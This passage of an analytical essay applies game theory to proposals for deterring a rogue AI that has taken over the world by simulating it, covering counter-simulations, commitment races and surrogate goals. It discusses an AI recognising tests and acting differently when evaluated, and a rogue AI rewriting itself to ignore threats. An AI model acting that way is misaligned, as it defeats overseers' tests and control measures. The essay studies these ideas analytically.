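The commenter dxu supported Soares by imagining an ideal reasoner that considers every computer program that could produce its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program that describes a real AI has to generate the branches and pick out the right one. dxu argued that a program that describes a simulated AI must also find the simulation inside a branch, so it is longer and less probable. Matolcsi answered that the program for the real AI must also specify a planet, a time and a place, so the two should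 be about equally long. Soares agreed for the case where the survivors could run only one simulation, but said that choosing among 2^*N* possible simulations would take another *N* bits.

After further argument, Matolcsi offered to bet $100 that a panel of judges would side with him. Soares agreed, but conceded the point while they were working out the terms in private. He now accepted that the simulations take place in branches that are ordinary products of physics, so the survivors' ignorance need not make the simulations improbable. The survivors could also wait for aliens elsewhere in their own branch to come close to launching a rogue AI, and simulate that AI instead of inventing one. Even if the survivors had to guess widely, an AI should accept their offer as long as it found the simulation convincing.

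Later, dxu returned to the dispute and argued that most of the histories survivors consider plausible happen nowhere in reality, so we should expect most of their simulations to differ noticeably from a real world. On this view, an AI that sees nothing odd about its world has some evidence that it is real.

This rejoinder is strongest against worlds that the survivors invent. But a young AI might not notice that its world's history is false, because it can't recompute the universe from the beginning to check. The argument also has little force against aliens who evolved on a real planet, because a survivor who rewards the AI that takes over their planet hasn't simulated anything. That AI still can't be sure that nobody is watching.

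### Simulations run by the other side

Lucius Bushnaq pointed out in a comment on Matolcsi's post that an AI that defeats humanity could later run its own simulations, in which a young AI can pursue its goals without penalty. If young AIs expect this, they have less reason to think that any simulation they are in is run by humans. Bushnaq gave a rough figure for how many such simulations the AI would need, which we can derive as follows.

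Let *p* be the probability that humans win and *s* the number of simulations they run if they do. If the AI wins instead, it runs *t* counter-simulations. Averaged over both outcomes, a young AI that has taken over its world could then be

- one of *ps* copies in human simulations,
- one of (1 − *p*)*t* copies in the AI's simulations, or
- the real AI, which exists with probability 1 − *p*.

The AI's probability of being in a human simulation is therefore *ps*/(*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 + *t*)). To lower this to some target *p′*, the victorious AI needs

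*t* + 1 = *ps*(1 − *p′*)/(*p′*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* and *p′* are both small, *t* is about *sp*/*p′*. Suppose humans have one chance in a thousand of winning and would run a million simulations. Without counter-simulations, a young AI would be about 99.9% sure that it was in one of them. To reduce that probability to 1/11, the victorious AI would need only about 10,000 simulations, one for every hundred that humans run, so the side more likely to win has the advantage in Elga's brain race.

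But an AI that adds up planets considers what depends on its choice as well as where it probably is. It can ignore counter-simulations, however many there are, if nothing real depends on what it does in them. In the example, complying would still gain it ten planets in each human simulation and lose it one if it were real. Matolcsi therefore replied that the victorious AI would need more resources to outbid humanity than to run simulations.

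An AI that wants only paperclips may find it difficult to give its copies a reason to kill the simulated humans. It would fill any planets it controls with paperclips anyway, so promising the copies paperclips offers them nothing extra. It would have to leave planets empty whenever the copies refused. Counter-simulations work better against an AI that cares about its own survival, or one that obeys whoever is most likely to be running its world.

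Bushnaq himself doubted that such an arms race would happen. He thought a sensible paperclip maximizer would consider only its chance of winning and how many extra paperclips humans would give it if they won. If Alice would almost certainly beat Bob in a fight over a pie, Bob can expect to negotiate only a small share, roughly proportional to his chance of winning. Simulating Alice doesn't make the share larger, and a share that small might let humanity survive for only a year instead of a billion years. Ryan Greenblatt replied that humans wouldn't need much, and guessed that a hundred-millionth of the expected resources would be enough to stop the AI from killing them.

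### Whether the AI could tell

This assumes that an AI can't tell it is in a simulation. Some participants in 2010 thought that a convincing simulation of a whole world would take too many resources. Others answered that an AI which had never seen the real world wouldn't know how much detail to expect, and that the simulators could edit its memory if it noticed anything. The critics replied that a very capable AI might still find small discrepancies, or work out that the physics it observed didn't allow such detailed simulations. But Matolcsi later pointed out that the world outside the simulation could have different physics.

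The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is more sceptical. Its page *What if we make it think it’s in a simulation?* discusses a plan in which developers train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this until it doubts that any world is real. The page argues that the AI would recognize the real world by its size, its simple physical laws and how well it explains the AI's own existence. For example, a stock market trade by a superintelligence might provoke a billion human trades within a day. Developers could easily fake a billion stupid trades, but they couldn't realistically fake how humans would react to a move cleverer than any the developers could have made.

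Matolcsi agrees that people with present technology couldn't fool such an AI, but his plan relies on far more capable simulators. In a footnote on plans like his, the supplement says that an AI might wonder about more powerful simulators but would have no particular reason to think they wanted it to spare humans. Some alien might equally be upset if the AI *didn't* kill humans.

If simulators who reward mercy and simulators who reward killing were equally likely and equally important to the AI, the two possibilities would cancel out. With ten planets at stake in each case, complying is worthwhile only if ten times the difference between their probabilities is greater than the probability that the world is real. Nelson and Matolcsi published their proposals partly to create such a difference. An AI can read that some humans would like to reward mercy, but it has no similar evidence of simulators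 who reward killing. This is weak evidence about what anyone will do in the distant future, but it makes simulators who reward mercy the more likely of the two.

Current models can sometimes recognize a test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 "sometimes reasons about the fact that it is being tested", according to the supplement's notes, which cite the model's 2025 system card. METR also found that the model changed its approach according to the kind of evaluation it thought it was in. We don't know from this how often the model reasons about being tested, and a model that spots an artificial test might not spot a simulation as detailed as the real world. Still, the finding counts against plans that rely on today's test environments. It also gives some support to the other half of the scheme, because it shows that a model's beliefs about being tested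 can affect what it does.

An AI could also fail to respond because it reasons badly. Nelson noted in his 2007 list that no AI has the resources to reason perfectly about probability, and that its shortcuts might lead it to reject the simulation hypothesis without good reason. Matolcsi imagined an AI that won't give up a planet it can see for the sake of simulators it has never met. He thought such an AI would probably be too limited to take over the world, but he wasn't sure, because some people who are very shrewd about politics would never take simulation arguments seriously.

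Even an AI that accepts the argument might kill many people before it complies. In a race with rival AIs, it might use weapons of mass destruction if it valued winning quickly more than the planets it would lose as a penalty for the deaths. Nelson later added that an AI which destroyed the world before considering the simulation hypothesis could still be a partial success if it changed its mind and recreated a world for people to live in.

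## Who commits first when one player can simulate the other

Simulating an agent before dealing with it also shows what it will do, even if nobody rewards or punishes the simulated copy. In the base game, this knowledge can decide which player commits first.

If the supplier runs a copy of the customer before signing the contract with the collection firm, and the copy refuses to pay even with a contract, the supplier doesn't sign and the customer gets 4. If the supplier signs first, the customer pays and gets 2. The customer can therefore gain from being easy to simulate, because a supplier that adapts to the customer's policy lets the customer commit first.

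### Paying to look

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) adds an option to any two-player game. One player, the simulator, can give up *c* in payoff to learn exactly what the other player will do, and then choose its best response. The other player doesn't know whether the simulator has simulated it. In effect, the simulator gives up *c* to make the other player commit to a move first.

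The table applies the model to the supplier's decision about the contract. Each cell lists the customer's payoff first.

| | Customer would pay if there were a contract | Customer would refuse anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier signs without looking | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Supplier doesn't sign | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| Supplier looks, then decides | 2, 4 − *c* | 4, 1 − *c* |

If somebody subsidises the simulation, so that *c* is negative, looking is the supplier's best option against either policy. The customer can count on this, so it refuses, which gets it 4 instead of the 2 it would get by paying. Kovařík and colleagues proved that, in general, a subsidised simulator always looks, so the simulated player is in the same position as someone who commits publicly before the other player acts. If looking costs more than it could be worth, the simulator never looks, and having the option makes no difference.

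If simulating the customer costs the supplier even a little, the customer can't rely on its advantage. Refusing is better for the customer only if the supplier is more likely to simulate it than to sign without simulating it. But a supplier that is sure the customer will pay has no reason to spend anything on a simulation, so it signs without one, and a customer that expects this pays. That outcome remains an equilibrium at any positive cost, as does the one in which the customer refuses and the supplier doesn't sign.

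When *c* is between 0 and 3/4, there is also an equilibrium in which the supplier looks half the time and signs without looking the other half, while the customer refuses with probability *c*. If *c* is 0.1, the supplier gets 3.6 on average and the customer gets 2. The customer does no better than if the supplier always signed first.

Being able to simulate the other player can leave the simulator worse off. In another of the model's examples, the only equilibrium without simulation gives the simulator 2 and the other player 1. Free simulation adds an equilibrium that gives the simulator 1 and the other player 2, and subsidised simulation leaves only that one. The simulated player gains because it can now commit to an action that would otherwise be worse for it whatever the simulator did.

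These results assume that the simulator chooses its best response to whatever it learns. Kovařík and colleagues exclude simulators that carry out threats against their own interest, and acknowledge that this limits how widely the results apply. If the supplier would sign even after watching the copy refuse, and the customer knew this, the customer would do better to pay. Being simulated gives the customer the first move only if the supplier hasn't already fixed its response.

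### When simulation helps both players

The main example in the model is about trust. Alice is considering letting an AI assistant, made by a company called Bobble, manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the assistant to defect, so she doesn't use it and neither side gains anything.

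Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the assistant will do. Both would do best if the assistant always cooperated, but then Alice could save the $7,000 by trusting it without checking, which would tempt Bobble to make it defect. In equilibrium, Alice's temptation to skip the check is balanced against Bobble's temptation to make the assistant defect.

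- Bobble's assistant defects 7% of the time. Blind trust then costs Alice an average of 7% × $100,000 = $7,000 in losses that she could have avoided by looking, which is exactly the price of looking.
- Alice trusts blindly one time in six and looks otherwise. Defecting then earns Bobble 1/6 × $150,000 = $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If the simulation were cheaper, Bobble would defect less. At a price of $1,000, it would defect only 1% of the time. Alice would still look just as often, because how often she looks depends on Bobble's temptation to defect.

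Kovařík and colleagues proved a similar result for every game in which both players would be better off if the simulated player could commit first. Given a technical condition on ties, simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium of the original game, as long as simulating takes little enough from the simulator's payoff. The result doesn't cover the base game, because the supplier gets 1 if the customer commits first but can get 4 in an equilibrium without simulation.

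In other games simulation does harm. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. It can also hurt both players. For example, two people might consider starting a business that would earn each of them 100. One would protect their share with a four-letter password, but the other could simulate them to learn the password and steal the money. The password's owner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns anything.

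### When the simulator learns only the odds

A simulator might understand an agent's code but be unable to predict the random numbers the code uses. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies a simulator that learns how likely each action is but not which one the agent will take.

This can undo the benefit of simulation. In their version of the trust game, Alice and Bob each get 20 if Bob's robot cooperates, but if it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Alice also loses 2 if she looks. Suppose Bob replaces a robot that always cooperates with one that cooperates 99% of the time. If Alice looks, she will still trust it. Bob can keep lowering the rate to 5/6, where trusting the robot gives Alice 0 on average. She then can't make up the 2 she would lose by looking, so she doesn't look, and in the only equilibrium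 she walks away as before.

The players do better if Alice can also trust the robot partially. Each of them then gets 10 if it cooperates, and Alice loses only 25 if it defects. If the robot cooperated less than about 88% of the time, Alice would switch from full to partial trust, which would leave Bob worse off. He therefore mostly submits robots that cooperate about 88% of the time. Full trust then gives Alice about 5.9 on average, which is enough to make looking worthwhile.

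The distinction also matters when a player gives in to threats only some of the time. In the base game, a customer that pays 24% of the time makes the contract unprofitable for a supplier that knows only the odds. A supplier that can predict each decision will sign exactly when the customer is going to pay. Ignoring the cost of prediction, the supplier then averages 0.24 × 4 + 0.76 × 1 = 1.72. The customer averages 3.52, less than the 4 it would get by always refusing.

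### Programs that read each other

So far only one player has been able to inspect the other. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who submit computer programs to act for them, where each program can read the others' code before choosing an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player can gain by submitting a different one.

His first example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players who choose actions directly will both defect. Suppose instead that both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ and the other player's program defects, so deviating is worse than cooperating even though the players meet only once.

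Tennenholtz extended this to other games using each player's *threat point*, the lowest payoff the others can force on a player that responds as well as it can. All players submit the same program, which carries out an agreed plan if the texts match. If one player submits a different program, the others' programs hold that player to its threat point. The players can therefore sustain any plan that gives each of them at least their threat point. Game theorists call results of this kind *folk theorems*, after a similar result about repeated games.

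In the base game, the customer's threat point is 2, because it can always get 2 by paying. The supplier's is 1, because if the customer refuses, the supplier must choose between 0 and 1. Suppose the players agree that the customer pays with probability *x* and the supplier relents if the customer refuses. If the customer submits a different program, the supplier's program punishes any refusal, so the customer gets at most 2. If the supplier submits a different program, the customer's program refuses to pay, so the supplier gets at most 1. The plan gives the customer 4 − 2*x*, which is at least 2, and the supplier 1 + 3*x*, which is at least 1, so neither can gain by deviating for any *x*.

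| Agreed probability of payment | Customer's payoff | Supplier's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |

Deterrence works completely when *x* is 1 and achieves nothing when *x* is 0. Both outcomes are possible in the model, and there is no reason in it to expect one over the other. But a threat to sue could be credible in the model, because the supplier's program serves as a commitment.

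### Conditional commitments and lopsided bargains

A commitment that depends on another player's commitment can lead to contradictions. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this problem by having each commitment device respond to the other player's choice of device, not to the action that device produces.

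In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. If both hire flexible lawyers, they get a cooperative settlement, and neither spouse gains by changing lawyers.

Kalai and colleagues proved that every two-player game has a set of such devices whose equilibria yield every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player at least their threat point, including payoffs that players can reach only by coordinating their random choices. Suppose two players can each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. If each player decides by tossing a separate coin, each gets 3 on average. If a lottery instead picks exactly one of them to fight, with equal chances, each gets 5 on average. The devices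 can run this lottery using random choices from both players, so that neither can rig it alone.

The same devices can support a lottery in which one player fights 80% of the time, giving that player an average payoff of 8 and the other 2. The disadvantaged player still has no reason to deviate, because deviating would trigger a fight and yield at most 2.

The devices are voluntary, in that either player may decline to use one and simply choose an action, but a player who declines can still be punished. A flexible lawyer is aggressive towards a spouse who comes without a lawyer, even if that spouse intends to cooperate. Similarly, a supplier's device could commit it to suing any customer that refuses to pay and hasn't adopted the agreed device.

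### Programs that run each other

Programs that compare texts are fragile. If two communities write slightly different versions of the cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the versions will defect against each other, even though both are meant to cooperate. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that runs the other program and copies what it does. Each program has a small chance of cooperating without running the other, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. The result resembles tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

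This works less well with three or more players. If one program simulates another and finds that it defects, it may be unable to determine whether that program defected first or was punishing a third. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs the same stream of random numbers. The numbers determine how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game the programs work through before they act. Each program can then check the whole history and punish whichever program defected first.

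With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain every feasible outcome that gives each player more than their threat point. Cooper and colleagues also proved that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. They did not determine exactly which outcomes are possible in that case.

The outcomes that programs can sustain also depend on how much information they have about each other. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) give each program only a belief about which program the other player submitted. If this belief is the same whatever the other player submits, the program has nothing to respond to, and its player is again choosing an action in the original game. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, greater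 transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models wrote programs for such games that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. This shows that the setting is becoming practical, but it does not show which of the many equilibria such programs will reach.

### Agents that don't know whether they are the copy

A deterrence simulation depends on the target's doubt about whether it is real, which most of these models leave out. In the example of Alice and Bobble, the assistant either doesn't know whether Alice has simulated it or can't react to that fact, and what happens in the simulation matters only as information. In Nelson's scheme, by contrast, the copy's fate deters the real AI.

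*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) models agents who are unsure whether they are real or simulated. Before two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a device shows them a simulation of themselves playing it. The simulated agents also watch a simulation before they act, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device does not run another simulation and the agents at that level must act immediately. Only the actions of the real agents, at the top level, affect anyone's payoff.

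An agent about to act has seen every simulation below it but can't tell whether there are any agents above it. It has a 1% chance of being real. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5. Both agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection in a simulation. An agent that defects now gets 5 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above it will see the defection and defect too, so the real agent gets 1. Defecting is therefore worth 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating.

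The game is equivalent to a repeated game with no known last round, and it has the same wide range of equilibria, some of them unfair. For example, one agent might have to let the other exploit it whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten, because refusing would end all cooperation.

These agents care only about the real world. They behave well in case they are being simulated, because a real agent will respond to what it sees in the simulation. Rewards and punishments for the copy don't affect their choice, so the threat to torture Dr. Evil's duplicate would not deter them. Matolcsi's offer of real planets could influence them, since a copy's decision would then have consequences outside the simulation.

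The model still differs from Nelson's situation in two ways. In the future where his rogue AI is real, nobody is left to watch a simulation and respond. And the agents in the model take part because their owners chose to let the device simulate them, whereas nobody would ask a rogue AI for its consent. Kovarik and colleagues expect that owners would agree to simulation only if they preferred the result to the ordinary game, which makes the unfair equilibria less worrying in practice.

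### Who moves first in Nelson's scheme

The order of commitments also differs. The supplier simulates the customer before deciding whether to sign, whereas in Nelson's first proposal a person sets the terms before there is any AI to simulate. If the announcement is binding, that person is in the position of the supplier that signs first. Running the copy in 2050 carries out the terms but doesn't affect what they are.

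Nelson's second-order promise changes this, because the friendly AI that later chooses the terms has to predict, perhaps by simulation, how rogue AIs would respond to different promises. If they would ignore every punishment but accept a generous reward, promising that reward is most effective. The humans give the rogue AI the first move by letting the friendly AI adapt the terms to the rogue AI's policy, just as the supplier gives up the first move by looking before it signs. According to the objection of May 2010, the rogue AI can get this advantage even when the humans have already announced their terms.

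The formal models also assume that the players know each other's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* notes that earlier work on commitment games and program equilibrium neglected private information, and proves a folk theorem for agents that can reveal such information conditionally. People in 2007 could not know what a future AI would want, so they couldn't be sure which penalty would hold it to its threat point. The AI, in turn, couldn't be sure that any penalty would follow, because it had no way to check whether they would keep their promise.

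## Whether self-modification defeats deterrence

According to the objection of May 2010, a rogue AI should make itself unable to understand threats before it first observes the outside world, so that anyone who simulates it has no reason to threaten it. This is risky because the AI has to make the change before it knows whether anyone simulates AIs like it, or what they do with copies that refuse to comply. Later in 2010, another LessWrong commenter worked out when the risk is worth taking.

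### When the change pays

The commenter considered Nelson's original rogue AI, which wants only to finish its calculation, C, and used three probabilities.

- *Pb* is the chance that the AI finishes C if it is real and turns the Earth into computing hardware.
- *Pg* is the chance that it finishes C if it leaves the Earth alone. This is lower than *Pb*, because somebody might switch the machine off.
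- *Pn* is the chance that the AI is not in a simulation.

An AI that can't understand threats seizes the Earth. If it is real, it finishes C with probability *Pb*. If it is a copy, the simulators shut it down and it fails. Its overall chance of success is therefore *Pb* × *Pn*. An AI that has left itself unchanged understands the threat and complies, so it finishes C with probability *Pg*. Self-modification pays only if

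*Pb* × *Pn* > *Pg*.

Suppose *Pb* is 0.99 and *Pg* is 0.90. Then the change is worth making only if *Pn* is above 0.90/0.99, or about 0.909. Deterrence holds if the AI thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that it is a copy.

The commenter added that an AI can't revise *Pn* by observing its surroundings, because a perfect simulation looks just like the real world. The result therefore depends on the AI's initial value for *Pn*. The commenter concluded that nobody should build an AI that doesn't believe the simulation argument.

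The formula assumes that somebody has made a threat, but an AI that hasn't yet looked outside can't know whether anybody has. Let *t* be the chance of a threat. Without one, both kinds of AI seize the Earth and do equally well, so the average gain from self-modification is *t*(*Pb* × *Pn* − *Pg*). With the numbers above and *t* at 1%, even an AI that is certain it is real gains only 0.0009. An AI that makes itself unable to understand threats may also misunderstand warnings and offers. If this would lower its chance of success by more than 0.0009, the AI should leave itself unchanged.

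### What simulators do with AIs that refuse

The formula also assumes that *Pn* is the same whether or not the AI modifies itself. But simulators choose which AIs to copy, and they may treat AIs that refuse differently. Suppose they run *r* copies for every real AI that refuses. An AI that refuses then has a 1/(1 + *r*) chance of being real, so refusing is better only if

*Pb*/(1 + *r*) > *Pg*.

With the same numbers, this holds when *r* is below 0.1. The table shows three cases.

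| What simulators do with known refusers | Refuser's chance of finishing C | Complier's chance | Would they threaten a known refuser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip them | 0.99 | 0.90 | No |
| Run one copy for every 20 real refusers | 0.94 | 0.90 | Yes, but too rarely |
| Run one copy for every real refuser | 0.495 | 0.90 | Yes |

If the simulators skip known refusers, an AI that refuses can be sure it is real. Refusing is then always the better choice if the AI gains anything from seizing the Earth, no matter how many copies of obedient AIs the simulators run. The 2010 objection concerns this case.

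If the simulators run enough refusers anyway, self-modification is a mistake. The commenter who gave the formula also argued that if people intend to carry out their threat even against an AI that can't understand it, the AI may realise this and decide to stay as it is. But running a refuser uses computing power and doesn't change what that AI does. The simulators would skip it if they could do so without other AIs expecting it, so, like the supplier in the base game, they need a commitment.

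If the simulators skip refusers, their scheme meets the first condition of the refusal test, and an AI can safely ignore it. The scheme fails that condition if they run refusers anyway, since an AI that ignores it may then be shut down. An AI could still refuse on the grounds that the simulators chose to run refusers only because they expected some AIs to give in, as with the people who throw stones marked "Threat". This refusal helps only if the simulators foresaw it when they chose the policy.

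The argument so far applies to an AI that cares about its own chance of finishing C. An AI that wants C finished in as many possible futures as it can has less reason to welcome simulators who don't create copies of AIs that would refuse. Let *f* be the chance of the future in which people build a friendly AI. If this AI refuses, it gets C only in the other future, so its result is (1 − *f*)*Pb*, whether the simulators shut down its copy or never create it. If it complies, and the simulators run its copy, it gets C with probability *Pg* in both futures. Refusing is better only if (1 − *f*)*Pb* > *Pg*. This is the commenter's inequality, except that the AI can't change *f* by modifying itself. With the same numbers, the AI should comply if *f* is above about 9%. If it made itself unable to understand Nelson's promise, it would be turning down an offered chance to get C in the future with the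 friendly AI.

### Commitment races

If simulators can commit to running refusers and AIs can commit to refusing, each side wants to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can end badly for both.

His argument is about agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how their present options came about. He calls them bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone they think will give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats unless they worry enough about their reputation. When two of them meet, the one that committed first can largely control what the other does.

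Committing first here means committing before learning of the other side's commitment. An agent adapts to any commitment it has learned about, so it has a reason to commit before it learns anything. The humans in Nelson's scenario made their announcement decades before the rogue AI would exist, but an AI that commits before reading it would still be first.

The base game shows why both sides might take the risk. Suppose the customer can commit to refusing but isn't sure that the supplier will find out before signing the contract. The supplier finds out with probability *v*, in which case it doesn't sign and the customer gets 4. Otherwise it signs and both get 0. The customer expects 4*v* from committing and 2 from staying flexible, so it commits if *v* is above one half. When *v* is 0.6, it expects 2.4 from committing and accepts a 40% chance that both sides end up with nothing. The supplier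 gets 1 if it doesn't sign. If it signs, it gets 4 if the customer is still flexible and 0 if the customer has committed. It therefore signs if it thinks there is more than a one in four chance that the customer is still flexible.

Agents can also clash when each only wants to protect itself. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One thinks demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution would give is bullying. The other judges demands by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in which each side gains the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Many years later the two AIs meet and end up in all-out war.

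In the base game, Nash's solution gives the supplier 3.5 if any failure to agree leads to a lawsuit. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the customer pays with probability 3/5 and each side gets 2.8. If the supplier commits to suing unless it gets at least 3.5, and the customer commits to refusing any demand above 2.8, they go to court and both get 0, although either solution would have given each of them more than 2.

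Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this problem may commit before they are wise enough to do it well. They would all benefit if they all waited and thought for longer, but each gains by committing a little earlier. He also thinks that AIs could make drastic commitments more easily than people can, because they could alter their own code. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

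One commenter replied that only agents who respond foolishly to a committed opponent get into such races. If an agent accepts unfair demands just rarely enough to make them unprofitable, as under Samin's rule, nobody gains by making such a demand early. Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably cope, but he wasn't confident that the first powerful AIs would be rational in this way. A third participant, who had thought about the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that it has a good solution even in theory and thought agents might have to compete to make the cleverest commitments as fast as they can.

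Kokotajlo suggested giving an agent a near-absolute rule against being exploited. The agent would check each plan with a classifier, a component trained to recognise exploitation. Such an agent needs a good definition of a threat, because opponents will look for demands that the classifier misses, and every false alarm may make the agent refuse a useful deal. A critic pointed out that even a perfect classifier wouldn't protect the agent from opponents who had already committed to punishing refusal. Kokotajlo accepted this but expected such opponents to be rare, because bullies gain less as more agents learn to resist them.

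In April 2025, the LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed the simpler defence of committing before you simulate the other side. This keeps the other side's commitments from influencing yours, but you also can't notice beforehand that the two sets of commitments conflict. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and claimed only that the proposal might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster. Someone else suggested a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can withdraw after seeing what the others have done.

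### Threats against threats

The order of commitments is uncertain in a race, but Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study what happens when the order is fixed and everyone knows it. They define an *absolute commitment* as one that nobody can revoke and that can depend on the content of other players' commitments. Their main example is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that its creator cannot control once it is running. An AI that irreversibly rewrote its own code and let others read it would be in much the same position.

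They introduce the idea with the letters that each new British prime minister writes to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, telling them what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate can deter an attack if the enemy knows about it. But suppose the enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the prime minister writes such an order. The order would then cause the attack it was meant to prevent. If the prime minister could commit first, Britain could instead announce that it will order no retaliation if its enemies order none. Otherwise, it will attack them pre-emptively.

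A supplier that commits first can also commit to suing every customer who refuses to pay, including those who have made themselves unable to. The customer then does best to remain able to pay. A promise to simulate AIs even if they are known to refuse is likewise a threat against self-modification.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game *Stackelberg resilient* if letting the players make absolute commitments, in any order, leaves the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The base game is not resilient. In games with more players, a third party may be able to protect the target, but only if it commits early enough. In one of their examples, with players we'll call Ina, Jon and Kay, Ina moves first. If she goes left, Kay chooses left or right, and if she goes right, Jon chooses. The table ranks the outcomes for each player from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

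| What happens | Ina | Jon | Kay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ina goes left, Kay goes left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ina goes left, Kay goes right | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ina goes right, Jon goes left | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Ina goes right, Jon goes right | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without commitments, Ina goes right and Jon goes left, which is best for both Jon and Kay. Commitments can change this as follows.

1. **Ina commits first, then Jon.** Ina commits to going left unless Jon commits to going right. If Jon defies her, Kay will go right and Jon will get his worst outcome. He gives in, and Ina gets her best outcome.
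2. **Kay commits before both of them.** Kay commits to going left if Ina makes this threat. Jon would now get his second-best outcome by defying Ina, which is better than giving in. Ina would lose by making the threat, so she doesn't make it, and the original outcome returns.
3. **Kay commits last.** By now Jon has either given in or defied Ina. If he has defied her, Kay will have to move, and she prefers going right. She has no reason to commit to going left just to help Jon, and Jon knows this, so he gives in.

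Threats of this kind can also make a target act against its interests even when the threatener gains nothing. In one escrow scheme that Landis and Schwartzbach analyse, a buyer and a seller both pay deposits to a smart contract. The seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to falsely claiming that the right item never arrived. A buyer who values the item at more than its price plus the deposit will agree, and lose the deposit. The seller is no better off, so the attack happens only if the seller is slightly malicious. A second escrow scheme with the same purpose is resilient to such threats.

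Working out whether a game is resilient is provably intractable in general, although an efficient method exists for two players who can see all of each other's moves. An AI that expects to deal with many other agents may therefore be unable to calculate whether committing first would help it.

### Redirecting threats to a harmless goal

A target that modifies itself to refuse all threats makes threateners worse off, which gives them a reason to commit before it does. The target can avoid giving them this reason by instead modifying itself in a way that changes what they will choose to threaten, without making itself harder to threaten.

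A *surrogate goal* is a new goal that the target adopts in the hope that threats will be aimed at it instead of at the target's original goals. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a page by the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann describes the new goal as a "honeypot". It can be as pointless as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across.

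Suppose the customer in the base game lets an agent negotiate for it, and the agent dislikes the supplier burning its own money exactly as much as it dislikes a lawsuit. The supplier can threaten either, and carrying out either one would leave the supplier with 0. Suppose also that the agent refuses one time in ten, whichever threat it faces.

| What the supplier threatens | Customer's average payoff | Supplier's average payoff |
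|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |
| Burning its own money | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 |

The customer gains because a failed threat no longer hurts it. The supplier does equally well either way, so it needs a small incentive to switch. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests that the agent could give in just as often to a harmless threat that is slightly less bad for the threatener to carry out. If burning money left the supplier with 0.1 instead of 0, the supplier would average 3.61 and prefer to burn money.

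Once the supplier has switched, the customer would like its agent to refuse every time, because refusing now gets the customer 4 whatever the supplier does. But if the supplier expected that, it would go back to threatening a lawsuit. So the supplier must be able to verify that the agent really cares about the money. DiGiovanni adds that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. Otherwise, someone with nothing to lose from a failed threat will decide how much to demand.

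The target also has to know how much each threat would harm the threatener. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, points out that threateners usually know this better than the target does, since the harm includes damage to their reputation and the reactions of third parties. For example, the supplier might fear ridicule for burning money more than disapproval for suing. If the customer makes the surrogate threat attractive enough that even this supplier would choose it, the customer gives other suppliers an advantage they didn't have before.

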